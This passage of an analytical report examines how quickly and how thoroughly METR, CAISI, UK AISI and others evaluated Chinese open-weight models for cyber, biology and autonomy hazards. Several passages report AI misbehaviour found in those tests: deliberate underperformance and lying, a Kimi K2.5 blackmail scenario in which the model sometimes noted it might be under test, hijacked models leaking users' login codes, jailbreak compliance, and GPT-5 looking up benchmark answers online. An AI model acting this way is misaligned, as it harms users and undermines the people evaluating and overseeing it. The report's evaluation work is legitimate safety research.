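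To test cyber capabilities, the laboratory used the Cybench hacking tasks and a test in which a model had to analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit without human help. In biology and chemistry, it tested models' hazardous knowledge and their ability to find errors in laboratory protocols. It also tested whether a model could install a working copy of itself on other machines, whether it would lie under pressure, and whether it would deliberately underperform in an evaluation. The study is the only multi-hazard test found for any DeepSeek or Qwen release in this period.

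The laboratory sorted its results into three zones. Green means routine deployment is acceptable, yellow calls for stronger safeguards, and red means development or deployment should stop. No model reached red in any domain, and none reached yellow for cyber. Most were green for self-replication and scheming, but several reasoning models were yellow. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in yellow, and said that firmer claims would require a more detailed analysis of how someone might misuse them.

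The biology result is less reassuring than METR's or the cyber findings because it leaves the question open. It is also hard to interpret, because the knowledge tests combine what a model knows and how often it refuses inappropriate requests into a single rating. The category name "uncontrolled AI R&D" is misleading too, since the category measures whether a model secretly pursues a different goal during its development, which is closer to scheming than to skill at AI research.

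Hardware limited this study too. The laboratory ran most of the open-weight models on eight A100 graphics processors, the same number and type that the Fudan researchers used in their main setup. It used vendor-run services for the DeepSeek models and Llama 3.1 405B. It tested Qwen3 only at 8 and 32 billion parameters. The listing rule puts those sizes in the same entry as the flagship, Qwen3-235B, but the results probably understate what the flagship could do.

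This was the first multi-hazard test found for Llama 3.1 405B, and it came 352 to 373 days after the model's release. The only Mistral model in the study was a small one with 24 billion parameters, so Mistral Large 2 remained untested.

In August 2025, 65 to 95 days after R1-0528's release, OpenAI compared it and one other Chinese model with gpt-oss-120b in a separate biology test.

### CAISI's report of September 2025

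The US government published its first detailed evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and of four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

DeepSeek's announcement of V3.1 offered the model on its chat service and linked to the weights, but it was undated. VentureBeat places the release in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists an open-weight DeepSeek model dated 21 August, which is consistent with V3.1. CAISI's single publication covering the three models came 253 days after the release of R1, 125 days after R1-0528 and, if the 21 August date is right, 40 days after V3.1.

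CAISI probably tested R1 late because the government decided late that it wanted such tests. NIST describes the evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. The long lag for R1 is therefore a poor measure of how fast CAISI can work.

The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Only the cyber benchmarks among them measured a hazardous capability. The other parts of the evaluation answer different questions:

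| Part of the evaluation | What it measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Ability to find and exploit security flaws | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 |
| Software engineering, science, mathematics | General ability | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| Agent hijacking | Whether planted instructions divert a model from its user's task | R1-0528 12 times as likely to follow them as leading US models |
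| Jailbreaking | Refusal of openly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards | R1-0528 answered 94%, US models 8% |
| Censorship | Repetition of misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as common as in US models |
| Cost | Price of reaching similar performance | One US model 35% cheaper than V3.1 on average |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

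The hijacking test measures how easily an attacker can turn a model against its own user, not whether the model could help a skilled attacker break into a protected system. Hijacking is easy to mistake for a hazardous capability because the hijacked agents did harmful things in the simulation, such as sending phishing emails and running malware. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that R1 tried to send out users' login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models.

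CAISI does not appear to have tested the models for dangerous biological ability. NIST's summary of the findings does not mention it. A later score table in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, and its science benchmarks are general knowledge tests. CAISI's DeepSeek report therefore counts as a single-hazard test for each of the three DeepSeek models.

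The same table gives results on two cyber benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 (closed) | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Cybench is the set of 40 competition tasks that Stanford researchers used to test Llama 3.1 405B a year earlier. In CVE-Bench, a model must write an exploit for a publicly known flaw and prove it works by causing a specific effect on a target server, such as creating a file. CAISI used its own version, which included some private tasks.

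DeepSeek's models improved quickly. V3.1 came out seven months after R1 and scored more than twice as high on Cybench. It still scored lower on both Cybench and CVE-Bench than gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. On this evidence, an attacker looking for a free model to help with hacking probably gained little from V3.1. The difference between V3.1 and R1-0528 on CVE-Bench is too small to mean anything, especially since the CVE-Bench logs that CAISI later analysed covered only 15 tasks.

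Based on those logs, the American lead also appears slightly smaller than the scores indicate. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online three times, and found no such cases for R1 or R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, several American models, including Opus 4, sometimes produced the required effect on the server without using the intended flaw. Three cases can't account for a gap of more than 30 points on Cybench, but they are a reason not to treat the scores as exact.

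CAISI's report also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates", and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that the findings could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI therefore had little reason to work hard to elicit the Chinese models' full ability, so the scores may be too low. However, METR, which had no such message to support, also found DeepSeek's models well behind the best American ones.

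### Refusal tests within two weeks

Security companies published results on R1 much sooner. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco, a networking and security company, and the University of Pennsylvania had published their test on Friday 31 January, 11 days after R1's release and almost five weeks before METR's report.

Cisco randomly chose 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation, and used an automated method to try to get each model to comply. R1 complied with all 50. According to Futurism, Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96% and o1-preview with 26%. If Llama faced the same 50 requests, it refused only two, which is too small a difference to be good evidence that R1 was worse. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance. Futurism also reported that Adversa AI, another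 security company, had found R1's safeguards very easy to bypass.

Cisco could work quickly because most of the test already existed. The requests were public, a program carried out the attacks, and the model only had to write a reply. METR had to adapt a scaffold to each model and run it repeatedly on tasks that could take up to 10 hours. R1's size was a greater obstacle for academics. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, a safety comparison from January 2025, used a 70-billion-parameter version because the larger models did not fit on the researchers' computers. Its results may not apply to the full R1, which is almost ten times as large.

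None of these tests showed whether R1's answers would help anyone do harm. A model that refuses less often is not necessarily more capable. o1-preview refused far more often than R1, but METR found the two about equally capable of working alone. R1 answered every prompt in Cisco's test, yet it had the lowest score of the six models on both cyber benchmarks in CAISI's table.

### Results for versions already replaced

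By the time CAISI published its report, DeepSeek had replaced all three models in it. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus on 22 September 2025, eight days before the report, and V3.2-Exp on 29 September, one day before it. V3.2-Exp went live on DeepSeek's app, website and API at once. DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus available until 15 October so that users could compare the two.

| Release | Tester | Lag | Had DeepSeek replaced it by then? |
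|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | METR | 48 days (6 weeks 6 days) | No, V3-0324 came 40 days later |
| R1 | METR | 44 days (6 weeks 2 days) | No, R1-0528 came 84 days later |
| R1-0528 | METR | 30 days (4 weeks 2 days) | No, V3.1 came 55 days later |
| R1 | CAISI | 253 days (36 weeks 1 day) | Yes, 125 days earlier |
| R1-0528 | CAISI | 125 days (17 weeks 6 days) | Yes, 40 days earlier |
| V3.1 | CAISI | 40 days (5 weeks 5 days) | Yes, 8 days earlier |

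CAISI published its result on V3.1 faster than METR had for V3 or R1, but DeepSeek had already replaced the model, 32 days after releasing it. The gaps between DeepSeek's releases ranged from 7 days (Terminus to V3.2-Exp) to 85 days (R1-0528 to V3.1), with a median of 63 days across the eight versions from V3 in December 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. A test published within four weeks of a release would usually have described the newest version, but an evaluator could not have known in advance when the next version would come out.

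The usefulness of a late test result depends on what has changed since the tested release. DeepSeek reported that V3.2-Exp performed about as well as Terminus on benchmarks, so CAISI's scores for V3.1 were probably a fair first estimate for both. But Terminus improved on V3.1 in coding and search, skills that could also help with hacking. The estimate for R1 was a much less useful guide to DeepSeek's current models, since V3.1 had already scored more than twice as high as R1 on Cybench.

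CAISI's V3.1 results are outdated but still have some value, because the model's weights are public and the scores apply to the copies that remain in use. Defenders can't use the scores to judge what DeepSeek's strongest model can do.

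## Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5

The next Chinese model that CAISI evaluated was Kimi K2 Thinking, and it published the results while the model was still Moonshot AI's newest flagship. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model on 6 November 2025 and replaced it with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. METR published a result 13 days after the November release, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days after. However, each test measured a single hazard, and neither dealt with biology.

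The closest public evidence on biology came in August 2025, when OpenAI compared its own open-weight model with the original Kimi K2. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking but did not fine-tune any of the Chinese models for harmful tasks. The comparison therefore gives only a lower bound on what Kimi K2 could do.

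### CAISI's cyber scores

CAISI ran K2 Thinking on eight capability benchmarks. Two covered cybersecurity, and the others covered software engineering, general science and knowledge, and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on the two cybersecurity benchmarks and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified |
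|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |
| gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |

NIST describes K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. In cyber, the whole improvement came from CVE-Bench, and the two models tied on Cybench. The CVE-Bench gap of almost 14 points amounts to about two tasks if CAISI used the same 15 tasks that appear in its later analysis of logs.

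The comparison with gpt-oss matters more for misuse, because attackers could already download that model for free. K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench and lower on Cybench, and the two models' average scores are within a point of each other. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 55%, which includes gpt-oss's score but not GPT-5's. On this evidence, K2 Thinking probably added little to what attackers could do with open-weight models, and it was clearly weaker than the best closed model in the table.

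CAISI's report was much narrower than its September report on DeepSeek. It covered only capability benchmarks, censorship and adoption, and left out agent hijacking, jailbreaking and cost. The omissions do not change the grade, which is single-hazard for both reports.

The short report also makes it harder to judge how well CAISI elicited the model's abilities. It refers readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods and doesn't specify how CAISI hosted K2 Thinking or how much computing it allowed for each task. CAISI (2026) gave both details in its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and checked its setup by reproducing one of the developer's scores. Without such a check, readers can't rule out that a configuration error lowered K2 Thinking's scores.

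The report covers the censorship test at about the same length as the cyber results. When CAISI asked questions in Chinese, K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

### METR's time horizon

METR estimated that K2 Thinking could complete tasks half the time when they take a human expert about 58 minutes, and 80% of the time when they take about 12 minutes. METR added the model to its public chart on 19 November 2025, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The result counts as a single-hazard test of autonomy.

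| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 53 minutes |

K2 Thinking was therefore about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier, and far behind the best American models that month. Its 13-minute lead over gpt-oss is less certain, because METR's confidence intervals for the DeepSeek models in June were several times wider than that.

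The figure could be too low because METR ran K2 Thinking through a hosting company, Novita AI, and faults in a host's software can weaken a model without anyone noticing. METR's tasks are private, so it needs a host that runs an open-weight model correctly and does not keep the data. CAISI avoids the risk of faulty hosting software for some models by running the weights on its own cloud servers, as it did with GLM-5.2, but that requires enough graphics processors to hold a very large model.

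A low time horizon would be less reassuring if an attacker could make up for it by trying repeatedly. Running an open-weight model again costs only computing time, and in hacking it is often obvious when an attempt has worked. The forum user louismegatron, in *louismegatron's Shortform*, used METR's data to estimate how many attempts a Chinese model would need to match an American one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

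r = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed 51% of the time with two attempts. By this calculation, two attempts were enough to match the other model in most comparisons, but K2 Thinking would need more than two to match Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level.

The calculation fails if p is an average over tasks that differ greatly. In an example from METR, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those with mixed results, one attempt per task would solve 50% of the tasks and two attempts would solve 58%, not the 75% the formula predicts. No number of attempts would solve more than 67%.

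After other forum users questioned the assumption that repeated attempts are independent, louismegatron checked the success rates task by task and agreed that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain task length, K2 Thinking almost always failed, while the American models sometimes succeeded. Repeated attempts probably make K2 Thinking more reliable on tasks it can already do, but give an attacker little help with longer ones.

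### No later Chinese model on METR's chart

METR's log of updates runs to 8 May 2026. In the 170 days between adding K2 Thinking and that date, METR added eight new models, all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It added no other Chinese model, including K2.5 and its successor, K2.6. METR also names three recent models that it had not yet measured, all American. No METR figure for a later Chinese model has turned up since May, though that is weaker evidence than the log.

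METR has limited capacity and says it tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy risk. Its stated criteria do not include a developer's nationality. If METR expects open-weight models to trail closed ones, it can reasonably focus on the strongest models, which are more likely to show a dangerous level of autonomy first. But Moonshot, unlike the developer of a closed model, could not have withdrawn K2 Thinking after a bad result.

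K2 Thinking's time horizon of 58 minutes also can't be compared directly with those of models that METR has measured only on the larger set of tasks it adopted in January 2026. METR re-estimated many American models on the new tasks, but no Chinese ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

### Testing time and publication time

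| Tester and event | Date | Time since release of K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| METR, published | 19 November 2025 | 13 days (1 week 6 days) |
| CAISI, end of the month of testing | 30 November 2025 | 24 days (3 weeks 3 days) |
| CAISI, published | 12 December 2025 | 36 days (5 weeks 1 day) |

CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking in November, within 24 days of its release. It published the results, including cyber scores, at least 12 days after it finished testing.

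Part of the wait was for download figures rather than hazard tests. CAISI compared K2 Thinking's first-month downloads with those of DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss, which it could not have finished doing before about 6 December. K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, which suggests that fewer people were in a position to misuse it. But CAISI could have published the cyber scores first and added the download figures later. It updated the page on 9 January 2026 anyway, so publishing in stages would not have been a big change.

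METR had much less room to be faster. It first has to find a host and see how the model behaves, then choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory those runs take a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force METR to restart some of them. Several people then review the runs flagged for possible cheating. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. It published after 13 days, so it must have started almost as soon as Moonshot released the model.

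METR published its K2 Thinking results faster than its reports on DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but in less detail. The DeepSeek reports took more than six weeks and included a separate test of AI research ability and an account of how the models failed. For K2 Thinking, METR's chart gives a time horizon and the success rates behind it.

### A broader evaluation of K2.5

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) is much broader than either test of K2 Thinking. It covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyber, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) and censorship. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, so the evaluation came out 60 to 119 days later, well over CAISI's 36 days.

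Because of its wider scope, the evaluation could earn a multi-hazard grade, which neither METR's result nor CAISI's could. The grade depends on what the model is able to do, so any refusal results in the weapons tests do not count towards it. This report therefore lists K2.5 provisionally as multi-hazard, based on the evaluation's scope.

In a misalignment test, UK AISI gave K2.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone, using a scenario designed by Anthropic. In roughly a quarter of the runs, the model's output apparently mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate of blackmail was similar in runs with and without such a mention, which is some evidence that K2.5 was not behaving well just because it was being tested. This is not conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The scenario measures a tendency rather than a capability, so it does not add to coverage of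 scheming.

CAISI's report and the K2.5 evaluation differ mainly in the questions they addressed. CAISI's report gave defenders an early comparison of K2 Thinking's hacking ability with that of other models, but didn't cover weapons or misalignment. The K2.5 evaluation covered both, but its results can't fill those gaps for K2 Thinking because it tested a different model. CAISI later tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI, in what NIST describes as preliminary cyber evaluations.

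## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: a one-week test and a three-week test

CAISI took 7 days to publish its results on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, compared with 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking. In July it published a longer report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 31 days after the model's release. The DeepSeek and GLM reports both count as single-hazard tests, because cyber was the only domain in which CAISI measured a dangerous ability. The DeepSeek report left out much, and its one cyber score is partly an estimate.

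DeepSeek (2026) announced V4 Pro as a preview on 24 April 2026, and people could use it that day on DeepSeek's website and through its API. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* reports that the company also posted the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that day, so the weights came out at the same time. CAISI tested the model in April, so it must have finished within six days of the release. It published its evaluation on 1 May and updated it the next day.

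### One hazard benchmark out of nine

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the scores as percentages, with two American models for comparison.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 (partly estimated) | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
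| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

Only CTF-Archive-Diamond measured a hazardous capability. It consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro scored 32%, less than half of GPT-5.5's score and the same as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

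CAISI did not report on V4 Pro's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking, both of which it had tested in DeepSeek's 2025 models. It did compare prices, and V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Still, a week is very little time to test a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended.

### How CAISI estimated the 32% score

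CAISI based the 32% on a subset of the challenges and estimated the full score with item response theory (IRT), a method from exam research. If two students answer different questions, their raw scores aren't comparable, because one set may be easier. IRT uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

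It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and that chance falls smoothly as tasks get harder and rises smoothly as they get easier.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and results from earlier models have determined the difficulties in the table below. A new model attempts only 20 of them, 10 easy and 10 medium, and solves 10. The best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. That value is 0, because 10 × 0.731 + 10 × 0.269 = 10. The formula then predicts the model's score on all 100 tasks.

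| Tasks | Difficulty δ | Number in the benchmark | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 30 | 73.1% | 21.9 |
| Medium | 1 | 30 | 26.9% | 8.1 |
| Hard | 3 | 40 | 4.7% | 1.9 |
| All | | 100 | | 31.9 |

The model solved 50% of the tasks it attempted, but its estimated score on the whole benchmark is 32%, because the subset contained no hard tasks. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to end near CAISI's figure.)

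With so few attempts, the estimate is very uncertain. The standard error of θ, summing over the 20 attempted tasks, is 1/√(Σp(1 − p)) = 0.50. This gives a 95% confidence interval for θ of about −1 to 1, which corresponds to benchmark scores of 19% to 46%. A larger subset would narrow this range, but CAISI does not say how many of the 285 challenges V4 Pro attempted or how it chose them. It also gives no error bar for the 32%.

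Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, measured the error in such estimates. They used a one-parameter model to predict full benchmark scores from random subsets of questions. With 64 questions, the average error was between 3 and 4 percentage points on law, medicine and mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than using the subset score itself. With 16 questions, these errors roughly doubled. On a translation benchmark, the average error with 64 questions was 13 points, compared with 2 for the subset score. The method may suit translation badly because answers earn partial credit, whereas a hacking challenge is either solved or not.

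The task difficulties are also estimates, which adds error beyond sampling error. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that some common ways of fitting item response models give unreliable results when the set of AI models is small or unusually distributed. AI evaluators usually have few test takers and many questions, the reverse of exam research. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well. CAISI had 35, but its one-parameter version estimates only one number per task, so it should be less affected than more elaborate versions.

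The formula also assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability. CAISI's report on V4 Pro describes one fit across all five domains. If that fit also produced the 32%, V4 Pro's results in mathematics and science affected its estimated hacking score, and probably raised it, because the model did better in those subjects.

None of these errors is likely to close a 39-point gap, so V4 Pro was almost certainly well behind GPT-5.5. Comparisons with weaker models are less certain. GLM-5.2 later scored 39.3% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Even if V4 Pro had attempted all 285 challenges, its standard error would have been about 2.8 points, and the 7-point difference between the two models would have fallen just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level.

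The rush to publish explains why CAISI used a partial run in May, but not why it was still using one in July. The GLM-5.2 report, published 11 weeks later, repeats V4 Pro's estimated 32%, again without an error bar, although nearly every other score in the table has one. This is odd because CAISI worked on NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which was meant to improve the statistics of AI benchmarks.

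### "About 8 months" behind

CAISI also used item response theory (IRT) to combine all the benchmarks into one ability score, on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. A model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead makes its odds about 3.1 times those of V4 Pro, so it should solve 76% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models available.

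DeepSeek itself estimated 3 to 6 months, according to The Next Web. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The stated margin of ±28 points on V4 Pro's score adds little uncertainty to the 8-month estimate, far less than the choice of benchmarks does. If the best American models rose steadily from about 800 points in August 2025 to 1,260 in April 2026, they gained nearly 60 points a month, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

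Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large gap to V4 Pro's poor results on three benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They object that CAISI extrapolated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset, keeps PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's table supports their explanation of the gap. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro scored within five points of Opus 4.6, and it was ahead on four of them. The three disputed benchmarks carried about half the weight in V4 Pro's overall score, because CAISI weighted the five domains equally and V4 Pro had only one benchmark each in cyber and abstract reasoning.

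That isn't necessarily a flaw, because all the models in CAISI's table scored 90% or more on all three mathematics benchmarks, so any real difference between them has to show up on the harder tests. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't seem to have favoured the American models. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, a reader noted that CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. The stronger objection is that the hacking run was only partial.

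Brand and Lambert also criticise the test setup. CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold, a loop with a fixed token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while developers train their models to work in more capable coding tools. *Model or Scaffold?* describes a study in which one model's score on SWE-Bench Verified varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the scaffold, and another, by Ndzomga (2026), in which changing the scaffold changed models' absolute scores but not their rankings. Testing every model in the same simple scaffold may therefore understate what V4 Pro could do for an attacker but still rank it correctly. Lambert thinks that closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

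Other measurements fall on both sides of CAISI's:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro and the best US models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026, combined index | 4 months on average |
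| DeepSeek | V4 Pro and the best closed models, its own estimate | 3 to 6 months |

The research group Epoch AI also uses IRT, so the method alone can't explain why its estimate is 4 months and CAISI's is 8. The split between private and public benchmarks probably explains more. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most percentage points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* warns that faulty outside hosts may also widen the gap on private tests, but CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself.

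CAISI's report also shows the gap widening over time. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with an Artificial Analysis index, in which the gap stays roughly constant, and suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI defends its method in the report, saying that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and held token budgets and scaffolds constant to keep the comparison fair. No later reply to its critics has turned up. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report drops ARC-AGI-2 and the abstract reasoning domain without explaining why.

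The 8-month gap is a poor guide to misuse risk because four of the five domains used to calculate it concern general ability, and the size of a model's gap can differ between mathematics and hacking.

### What CAISI added for GLM-5.2

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. It ran all 285 hacking challenges on GLM-5.2 and added a second cyber benchmark, ExploitBench, for which V4 Pro has no score. The table gives percentages with standard errors.

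| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not tested | 32 (partly estimated) |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's V8 engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 flags, for steps ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, but it could have earned many of them for early steps, so the score is not the share of cases in which it took full control.

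GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in a later joint test by CAISI and UK AISI, mainly of Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The three-point difference between the tests is larger than the standard error would suggest, so a difference in setup probably contributed.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. CAISI fitted a separate item response theory (IRT) model for cyber, so mathematics results could no longer affect the cyber estimate.

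The missing V4 Pro runs weaken the evidence for CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The two models were within about two points of each other on the seven non-cyber benchmarks, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on two of them. GLM-5.2's largest lead by far was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate.

CAISI turned off the American companies' system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that screen requests, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. Because ordinary users of those models face these filters and people running GLM-5.2 on private hardware do not, a closed model's practical advantage for a would-be attacker is smaller than the scores suggest. However, CAISI left each model's refusal training in place and did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with that training removed.

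#### Hijacking and safeguards

The longer report also covers agent hijacking. CAISI had GLM-5.2 work in a simulated office and tried 31 publicly known attacks, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, using whichever worked best against each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's R1-0528 was much easier to hijack in CAISI's 2025 tests.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. The ranking is tentative because this second test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting it, with five runs.

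The safeguard tests are more directly relevant to misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks on these requests, and the best jailbreaks tended to make the answers less detailed. An attacker hardly needed a jailbreak, though, because the model refused none of the exploit-development tasks.

GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the test did not measure biological capability. Grading them would have required experts or a question set with known answers, like the hazardous-knowledge tests that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had used a year earlier. CAISI spent three times as long on GLM-5.2 as on V4 Pro but published a measure of dangerous ability only for cyber.

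The longer test therefore added a complete hacking run, a second cyber benchmark, error bars and three sets of results on security and safeguards. Some of these additions may have had little to do with the extra time. For example, CAISI may have needed weeks to rebuild ExploitBench in its own software, and could not have used it in April however fast it worked. A quick first result followed by a fuller one would have served defenders better than either report alone, but CAISI published no fuller report on V4 Pro.

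### UK AISI's analysis of both models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. The institute chose each model because it was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. It used two kinds of test, both different from CAISI's.

The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

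| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
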